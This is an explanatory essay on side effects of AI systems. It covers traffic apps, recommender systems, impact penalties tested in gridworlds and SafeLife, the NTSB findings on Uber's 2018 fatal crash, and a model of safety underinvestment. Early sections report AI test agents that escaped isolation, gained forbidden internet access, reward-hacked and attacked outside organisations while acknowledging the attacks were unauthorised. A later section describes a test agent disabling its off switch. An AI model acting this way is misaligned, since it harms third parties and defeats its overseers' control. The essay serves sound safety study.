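Residents of a back street have some advantages over other outsiders, because they can see the cars, discuss the problem with their neighbours and ask the council to act. Other drivers are harder to classify as outsiders, since everyone on a crowded road both causes the delay and suffers from it. Kulynych and colleagues note that heavy use of traffic apps can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those who have never installed one.

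Much of the harm from recommender systems falls on their users. Kulynych and colleagues would still call this an externality, and they give addiction as an example. Under economists' stricter definition it is not one, because users take part in the exchange of attention for content. The outsiders are the people users come to think less of, some of whom may not use the site. They cannot trace a stranger's hostility to a ranking formula.

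The organisations that AI agents broke into are the easiest outsiders to identify, and a company can add up what an intrusion cost it once it has discovered the intrusion. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected in its case, and neither had noticed anything.

Knowledge of the harm also differs. The economics of the two-road example is about a century old, and newspapers have reported on diverted traffic since at least 2017, so navigation companies have had plenty of time to learn about the general problem. That record doesn't show what any company knew about a particular street, or whether it decided to tolerate the traffic there.

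Twitter's experiments tracked time on the site, so Twitter could not tell from them that users disliked the political tweets. Milli and colleagues learned this by asking users, but they note that platforms rarely have such answers, because few users fill in surveys or press a button to reject a post.

OpenAI had more direct warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day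 before the breach.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, which he called "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. These were not all successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If they are accurate, they weaken any argument that the company could not have expected such an attack.

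In Anthropic's case, by contrast, neither the company nor its contractor knew about the internet connection until the July review. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran could have revealed it sooner.

### Whether more competence means more harm

For navigation apps, the number of users seems to matter more than the quality of the software. An app that maps every alley can send cars down streets that an older app would have missed, but residents will hardly notice if only a few drivers use it. In the two-road example, once everyone is on the back road, a more capable app with the same objective cannot slow the journey any further.

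A recommender that predicted engagement more accurately might show people more of what makes them angry, or it might find things that hold their attention for better reasons. The Twitter study cannot show which would happen, because it examined one algorithm at one time.

The evidence on agents is mixed. An agent that could not break into computer systems would not have harmed Hugging Face, even if it was trying to pass a test. OpenAI reports that reward hacks have become more complex as its models have improved. It also found that attempts to probe beyond the limits of a task, some of which training rewarded, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

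In Anthropic's incidents, however, the newest model behaved best. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on. The second suspected that its target was real, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped when it found evidence that the target was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents that also differed in other ways.

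Skill at breaking into computers increases the damage an agent can do, while skill at recognising a real target can reduce it, but only if training has also given the agent a reason to stop. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. Other agents read the same messages and declined to take part. A better understanding of the scorer would also have helped, because the attack would then have served no purpose, but the agents would still have cheated on the test.

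The number of agents matters, just as the number of drivers does. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a thousand will do to other people's computers.

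## Can a system be built to take account of its side effects?

Engineers can add a separate penalty for each harm they think of, as they do in self-driving planners for crossing a lane line. But almost any action has many effects, and nobody can list all the bad ones in advance. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call this a version of the "frame problem", the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of describing everything an action does and does not change.

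Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work without a complete list of changes to avoid. Designers can penalise a system for any change to its surroundings, let it learn from people which changes they mind, or include other people's prospects in its objective. They can also forbid some changes outright, but someone then has to list those changes.

### Penalising change

An *impact penalty* is a term added to an objective that charges the system for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent (any system that selects actions) a total reward at each step of

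r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some *baseline* state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot crossing a room can go round a vase and lose only a little time, so even a modest penalty will make it avoid the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so β must be low enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty.

One way to measure d is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad, since neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which averages the loss over every possible state s of the world:

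d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty does not fall when states become easier to reach.

One test of relative reachability uses a small grid where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner. It did the same when the penalty depended only on whether it could return to the baseline state, because neither route allows an exact return. With relative reachability it took the longer route, since a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

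*Attainable utility preservation*, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designers supply N auxiliary goals, which can be random. In the 2020 version, the reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after the action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Random auxiliary goals can work because a harmful act tends to interfere with many goals. Spilt paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers should have specified but didn't.

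Suppose an agent in a grid like the one with the box earns 10 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each move. Cornering the box takes 4 moves, which leaves 6 points, and pushing it aside takes 6 moves, which leaves 4. Each auxiliary goal is worth 10 points minus the moves it would need, or 0 if it has become impossible. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity only the push incurs a penalty.)

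| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After cornering the box | After pushing it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box by the window | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Box by the shelf | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent at the charger | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Average change | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Cornering the box now scores 6 − 4λ, and pushing it aside scores 4 − λ. If λ is 1, the scores are 2 and 3, so the agent pushes the box aside. If λ is below two-thirds, it corners the box. If λ is above 4, both routes score less than zero, and the agent does best by standing still.

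Real experiments show the same pattern. In the 2019 grids, agents with a small λ caused side effects, and those with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the run. The agent could then pursue no auxiliary goal, so it also incurred a penalty of λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That is safer than starting low, but someone still has to notice if the agent starts doing harm before it becomes useful.

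### The choice of baseline

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world at the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent using relative reachability with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because it could not return the world to its starting state once the customer had eaten the dish.

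Designers can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it could fall and break. With this baseline, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counted as a lasting change.

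A third baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Saving the vase then incurs only one penalty, and the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. The software also has to simulate what happens next, because putting a vase on a belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoided the bad behaviour in all three grids.

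But doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent does nothing. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would be worse. If a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance does nothing, it stays where it is. It would therefore not be penalized for staying there, however long the ambulance waited, and might even be penalized for moving.

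A better default for the moving car would be to follow the road, and for the stopped car it might be to clear the lane. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task. A robotaxi's designers would also have to know that blocked lanes were a problem, and if they knew that, they could penalise blocked lanes directly.

Designers must also decide whether to penalise gains in ability as well as losses. In one of the 2019 tests, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the switch. Staying on would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal, so penalising only losses gave it no reason not to disable the switch. Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses. The version that could plan ahead accepted being switched off, but a simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch. Krakovna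 and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

### Tests in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds based on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Its reward does not depend on green cells, and the researchers counted damage to them as a side effect. They measured this damage by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

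The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced by compressing images of the game into one number. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. The table compares the agent's results with those of one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 27.8% | Higher |
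| Build patterns in a static world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have helped the agent learn faster.

A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green cells better in two of the static tasks, but the agent with this penalty earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually wandered without earning any reward. A city street is also full of changes that a car did not cause, so the cruder penalty would probably do badly there too.

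The main results used a final λ of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. In the main comparison, they also tested each agent in the worlds it had trained in. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, but the penalised agents still caused fewer than the unpenalised ones.

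The penalty also doesn't make training safe, because an agent can do serious damage before it learns not to. That matters little in a simulator, but it would matter for a car that learned on public roads.

A more basic limitation is that both methods measure the agent's own abilities. They protect a vase because the agent might need it intact for another goal. But a robotaxi that delays an ambulance by two minutes may be just as able to pursue its other goals afterwards, so both methods may miss the delay. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but these are also the agent's own tasks.

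### Learning from people which changes matter

Another approach is to ask people. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that begins with no knowledge of its side effects. It collects feedback, uses it to train a model that predicts the penalty for each action, and then makes a new plan.

The agent first works out the best possible performance on its task, then reduces side effects as far as it can while giving up no more than a set amount of that performance, called the *slack*. Because the agent does not add the penalty to its task score, the designers do not have to decide how many seconds of travel time a dirty rug is worth, though they must still choose how much delay to accept.

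One of their tests used a simulated car on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Each move carried a travel penalty of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carried a separate splashing penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 if not. Suppose a journey takes 20 moves and crosses three puddles, one of them beside a pedestrian. At full speed, the travel penalties add up to 20, and so do the splashing penalties. Slowing down for every puddle raises the travel total to 23 and removes the splashing, so this requires a slack of 3. With a slack of 1, the car can slow down for only one puddle, which should be the one beside the pedestrian.

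With a slack of zero, the car would soak the pedestrian to save a single point of travel cost, even though the penalty is 10. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is not meant for safety-critical harm, since the task always comes first. They also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, by comparing the best plan overall with the best plan that uses no harmful actions. If every plan uses harmful actions, someone has to choose the slack.

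The kind of feedback made a large difference. Corrections, in which a person replaces each of the agent's bad actions with an acceptable one, needed the fewest examples. But they require somebody to watch the agent constantly, which would defeat much of the purpose of a driverless car. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples, as long as the person rejected mild harms as well as severe ones. Demonstrations were less reliable because they taught the agent nothing about situations that the demonstrator never entered.

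*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a version of the method in which the agent ignores the feedback and returns to its original plan if the new plan would exceed the slack. The people who gave the feedback might reasonably expect at least a partial improvement.

Who gives the feedback also matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues base the penalty on how much the *user* minds a side effect, so a robotaxi company would have to ask pedestrians, as well as passengers, about puddles. Feedback is also useless if the agent can't represent what people are complaining about. The simulated car could learn to slow down near pedestrians because its description of each square included whether a pedestrian was nearby.

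*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* proposes that people alter the surroundings instead of the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Similarly, a city could drain the puddles. Such changes can remove side effects that the agent cannot avoid, but the city would be paying to fix a problem caused by somebody else's cars, whereas Amazon paid to help its own robots.

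### Including other people's interests

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. Leaving aside a discount for delay, the agent receives α₁ × r₁ at each step, where r₁ is its own reward. When it finishes, it also receives

α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world. Each V is one possible measure of how well others could do from there, and P(V) is the probability that it is the right one. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent takes no account of anyone else.

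In one experiment, two agents had to build a box in a factory with only one key. Both acted at the same time, so the first agent's total reward combined its own reward, with a weight of 1, and a share of the second agent's reward as it arrived.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent did | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
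| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returned the key before leaving | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key but saved the second agent 90, so even a tiny weight was enough to make the first agent return it. A higher weight only changed which agent had to wait. In a similar experiment where one agent followed the other, large weights led the first agent to give up many points to save the second agent the same number or fewer.

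This method comes closest, of those described here, to internalising an externality. When both weights are 1, the agent counts a loss to somebody else as much as its own, as a factory owner would under Pigou's tax. But the factory owner pays the tax in money, whereas the caring coefficient affects only the agent's calculations, and a developer can set it to zero without paying anything.

Somebody also has to decide whose interests count, and how much. In another grid, the shortest path to the exit runs through a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. If the first agent gives the owner's interests no weight, it walks through the garden. If it gives them the same weight as its own, it goes round. If it gives them ten times that weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects the garden but forces a third agent to take the longer path as well.

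A system's side effects depend on how its designers combine people's interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a grid on which several agents each want to play with a doll, and the first agent can leave it anywhere. The first agent left the doll near most of the others when it maximised the average outcome, and closer to the most distant agent when it maximised the worst outcome. When it was penalised for harming others but given no credit for helping them, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

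People may also record their gains and losses on different scales. If the garden's owner recorded a loss of 200 instead of 20, the agent would give the owner ten times as much consideration. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that this is an old philosophical problem and that adjusting the weights may not solve it. They also leave open how an agent would learn what others value. A robotaxi might detect an ambulance and estimate its delay, but its sensors cannot show how ill the patient is.

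Adding the extra term only at the end can also give an agent a reason never to finish. A car penalized for where it parked, for example, might keep driving instead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the agent is penalized for every step, future rewards are not discounted, and the agent has some way to finish.

### Rules the planner may not break

Any weighted penalty for side effects still lets a large enough gain on the task justify the harm. Hard constraints, like those in Koopman and Widen's definition of vehicle safety, prevent this trade-off.

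The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a method for an agent that is unsure what it is allowed to change. The agent treats every feature it might be forbidden to change as locked, and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds no such plan, it asks a person which features it may unlock. In a later version, the agent stops work if side effects are unavoidable, which would be a poor rule for a robotaxi in a traffic lane.

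Constraints can also forbid too much. Krakovna and colleagues note that a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, even if someone wanted one. A list of constraints may also be incomplete, since Turner and colleagues point out that a complete list is as difficult to write as a complete reward.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested constraints on programs that changed over 12 generations of editing. The original programs already did their permitted tasks correctly, so the useful improvement was to do the same work with fewer resources. One way to do that is to skip necessary actions or checks. A guard on what the programs could execute prevented unauthorised effects, but it did not ensure that they took required actions, so later generations could still fail to do their permitted tasks. Similarly, a rule that stops a robotaxi from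 entering a closed street does not make it pull over for a fire engine.

### Using these methods outside simulations

The experiments with impact penalties, feedback and considerate agents all took place in simulated grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. Turner and colleagues' results in SafeLife a year later were a real advance because SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids.

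Relative reachability is especially hard to scale up because its exact form compares every state with every other. An agent and one box can occupy a 15-by-15 grid in 50,400 ways, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs of states. Adding a second, different box multiplies the number of pairs by almost 50,000. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead. Attainable utility preservation avoids this calculation, but the agent still has to learn how well it could do at each auxiliary goal.

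All of these methods also depend on accurate predictions. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that a plan can have real-world side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. An impact penalty, for example, would not have helped the woman the Cruise robotaxi failed to detect.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far companies already use such methods. Waymo, for example, does not publish its cars' objective. Hard constraints are easier to find, such as California's rule that robotaxis must leave an area when officials close it.

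OpenAI also meant the isolation of its test agents to be a hard constraint, but some of them got round it. An impact penalty might have given them a reason not to attack Hugging Face, but only if it counted gains in ability. The stolen credentials increased what the agents could do, so a penalty on losses alone would not have counted the theft. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a paper on supervising AI systems, likewise explains that penalising gains as well as losses helps remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

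"Doing nothing" is also easier to define for an agent that types commands than for a car on a winding road, because the agent can just not send the next command. It is difficult to estimate how each command would change the agent's abilities across thousands of files, accounts and other people's computers. The SafeLife agent made such estimates for one auxiliary goal, after a million steps of practice in a game it could restart whenever it did damage.

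## Why did Uber's test car not brake for Elaine Herzberg?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. It is the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The fullest account of why the car still hit her is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which covers both the software's mistakes and Uber's decisions about how to test it. Uber gave the car's data to the board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, so the causes of this crash are much better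 documented than those of most robotaxi incidents.

### The last six seconds

The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software normally assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

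| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
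| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Two positions a second apart would have shown Herzberg moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. When it kept one class long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

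At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then classified the situation as an emergency, in which Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking. After that second, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

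### The limits on emergency braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by slowing by more than 7 metres per second every second, or by increasing its braking very abruptly. During the one-second delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began.

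If the hazard remained, the car would brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound the alarm and slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay increased the risk to anyone in front of the car. Fewer false alarms would make the ride smoother, although Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier. They could also protect the drivers behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the report does not say how often sudden braking was the reason.

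The investigators accepted that a delay might be technically reasonable in software that still made many errors. They objected more strongly to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. False alarms are a weak justification for that design, because the software had already spent a second checking the hazard.

A rough calculation shows how much these limits mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The steady braking needed to stop in that distance is

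v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

This deceleration is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could achieve on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed about all its remaining time to reach full braking force. With that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph even without the one-second delay.

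Predicting Herzberg's path earlier would have helped far more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle staying in the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped in about 42 of the 48 metres available without exceeding either limit.

### Switching off Volvo's braking system

The Volvo came with its own system for warning drivers about pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

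According to the final report, Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brakes had no way of deciding which system to obey if both sent commands. Early coverage confused these reasons with concern about false alarms, to which the final report attributes the delay in Uber's own braking. Fortune (2018), for example, reported that Uber had disabled Volvo's system to reduce the potential for "erratic behavior".

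Switching off Volvo's system saved Uber the work of solving these problems but left people in the car's path with less protection. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting commands. Uber was running both systems together when it resumed testing nine months later.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian function was meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, which makes Volvo's results more credible.

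The airbags and seat-belt tensioners, which protect the people inside, stayed on. Uber said every system required by federal standards still worked, but those standards did not require automatic braking.

### Pedestrians outside crosswalks

The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movements, but only if it consistently recognised them as a pedestrian.

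The report gives no reason for this gap. Leaving the feature out presumably saved development time, but it put people who crossed between junctions at risk. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely saw such pedestrians. Uber's cars had already driven this test route about 50,000 times.

### One operator instead of two

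Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier by installing a tablet, and gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that this change allowed it to run more test cars.

Of all these decisions, cutting the operators in each car from two to one most clearly traded safety for faster development, since the same number of operators could now run twice as many cars. Other road users bore most of the added risk. The remaining operator also had a harder job, because she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

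The preliminary report, as quoted by KQED, said that the car's system "relies on an attentive operator to intervene". According to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018), the report also said that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected this, stating that the system did sound an alarm, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

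### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, through her account, throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before it. She said she had been attending to Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at the time. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

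The investigators also considered this kind of distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had reason to expect that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

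The report attributes Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations filled that role without any experience in safety management.

According to the report, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk also contributed to the crash, and the methamphetamine in her blood had probably impaired her judgment or perception. The report also lists Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a factor. The state did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if they kept a person in the car, and it still did not when the report appeared, 20 months after the crash.

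Federal regulators asked developers to submit safety reports voluntarily. Only 16 had done so, although 62 held testing permits in California. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that federal regulators should "put safety first and technology advancement second".

### The legal outcome and Uber's changes

The NTSB's findings do not establish legal liability. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled on confidential terms ten days after the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

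After the crash, Arizona also suspended Uber's permission to test, and Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. Because the settlement is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the cost of Herzberg's death the company bore.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a second person back in each car and a camera system that alerted operators who looked away from the road. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

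In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. This is good evidence that the software changes addressed this crash, but weaker evidence that the software would handle unfamiliar situations, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times as much room to brake as one at 25 mph, and its software has to identify hazards from further away, where mistakes are more likely. The delay may therefore have prevented more false alarms at the old speed than the new results suggest.

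### Did engineers disable the brakes to go faster?

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and restricted its own. People often summarise this as engineers disabling the brakes to speed up development. Fewer false alarms may have meant fewer interruptions to testing, but the NTSB's report does not give that as Uber's reason.

But the car's ordinary brakes worked, and its software could use them to stop at traffic lights or for a hazard it recognised early enough. The summary leaves out the 4.4 seconds in which the software tracked Herzberg without determining that she was walking into the car's path. It also leaves out the operator and the decision to have only one, which Uber explicitly connected with expanding its testing.

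The crash was mainly a failure of perception and prediction, judged by the earlier test of whether a more competent system would still cause the harm. A car that recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and tracked her consistently would probably have stopped, even with Uber's limits on braking. But Uber knew that its unfinished software would make mistakes, so the safety of people outside the car depended on the backups.

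Suppose a car has three backups, each of which fails to prevent a crash one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 emergencies. Removing one backup raises this to once in 100, and removing two raises it to once in ten. An engineer reviewing one removal may reasonably expect the other backups to prevent a crash, without noticing that colleagues are removing those too.

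## Why would a developer spend too little on safety?

Uber reduced its staffing needs by switching from two operators to one in each test car, but other people bore the risk. A company that keeps all the savings from a decision but pays for only part of the harm has a reason to spend less on prevention than would be best for society as a whole. The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the harm the company pays for.

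### A worked model

Suppose a developer spends s on safety, and the expected harm from its system is

100 / (1 + s)

In an invented example, where the units could be millions of pounds, the expected harm is 100 if the developer spends nothing on safety. Spending 1 reduces it to 50, and spending 4 reduces it to 20. Each further unit prevents less harm than the one before, as tends to happen once engineers have fixed the easiest problems.

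The developer bears a fraction f of the harm, through compensation, fines, lost sales or anything else that costs it money. Its own total cost is therefore

s + 100f / (1 + s)

It does best to keep spending until one more unit of safety saves it only one unit of harm. A small increase in s reduces the developer's share of the harm at a rate of 100f / (1 + s)². Setting this equal to 1 gives (1 + s)² = 100f, so

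s = 10√f − 1

| Developer's share of harm (f) | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Spending plus harm | Part of the harm that others bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 7 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A developer that bears all the harm spends 9 on safety. This is also the best amount for society, because the developer's costs then equal everyone's combined costs. A developer that bears only a quarter of the harm spends 4. Spending a fifth unit would cut the harm from 20 to about 16.7. That would save other people 2.5 but the developer only about 0.8, which is less than the unit costs.

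Even at the best level of spending, an expected harm of 10 remains, so an accident is not proof that a developer spent too little. In the table, a modest gap between private and social costs does little damage. A developer that bears 64 per cent of the harm wastes only 0.5, whereas one that bears 4 per cent wastes 32. A developer can also spend too much. If it paid four times the harm it caused, it would spend 19 on safety and the total would be 24, the same as when it pays a quarter.

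### What lowers the developer's share

Some harm is spread so thinly that nobody seeks compensation for it. If a stopped robotaxi makes 200 drivers five minutes late, they lose more than 16 hours in total, but no single driver loses enough to hire a lawyer. Harm that takes years to appear may also cost the developer little, because the company may have closed by then and the managers responsible may have left.

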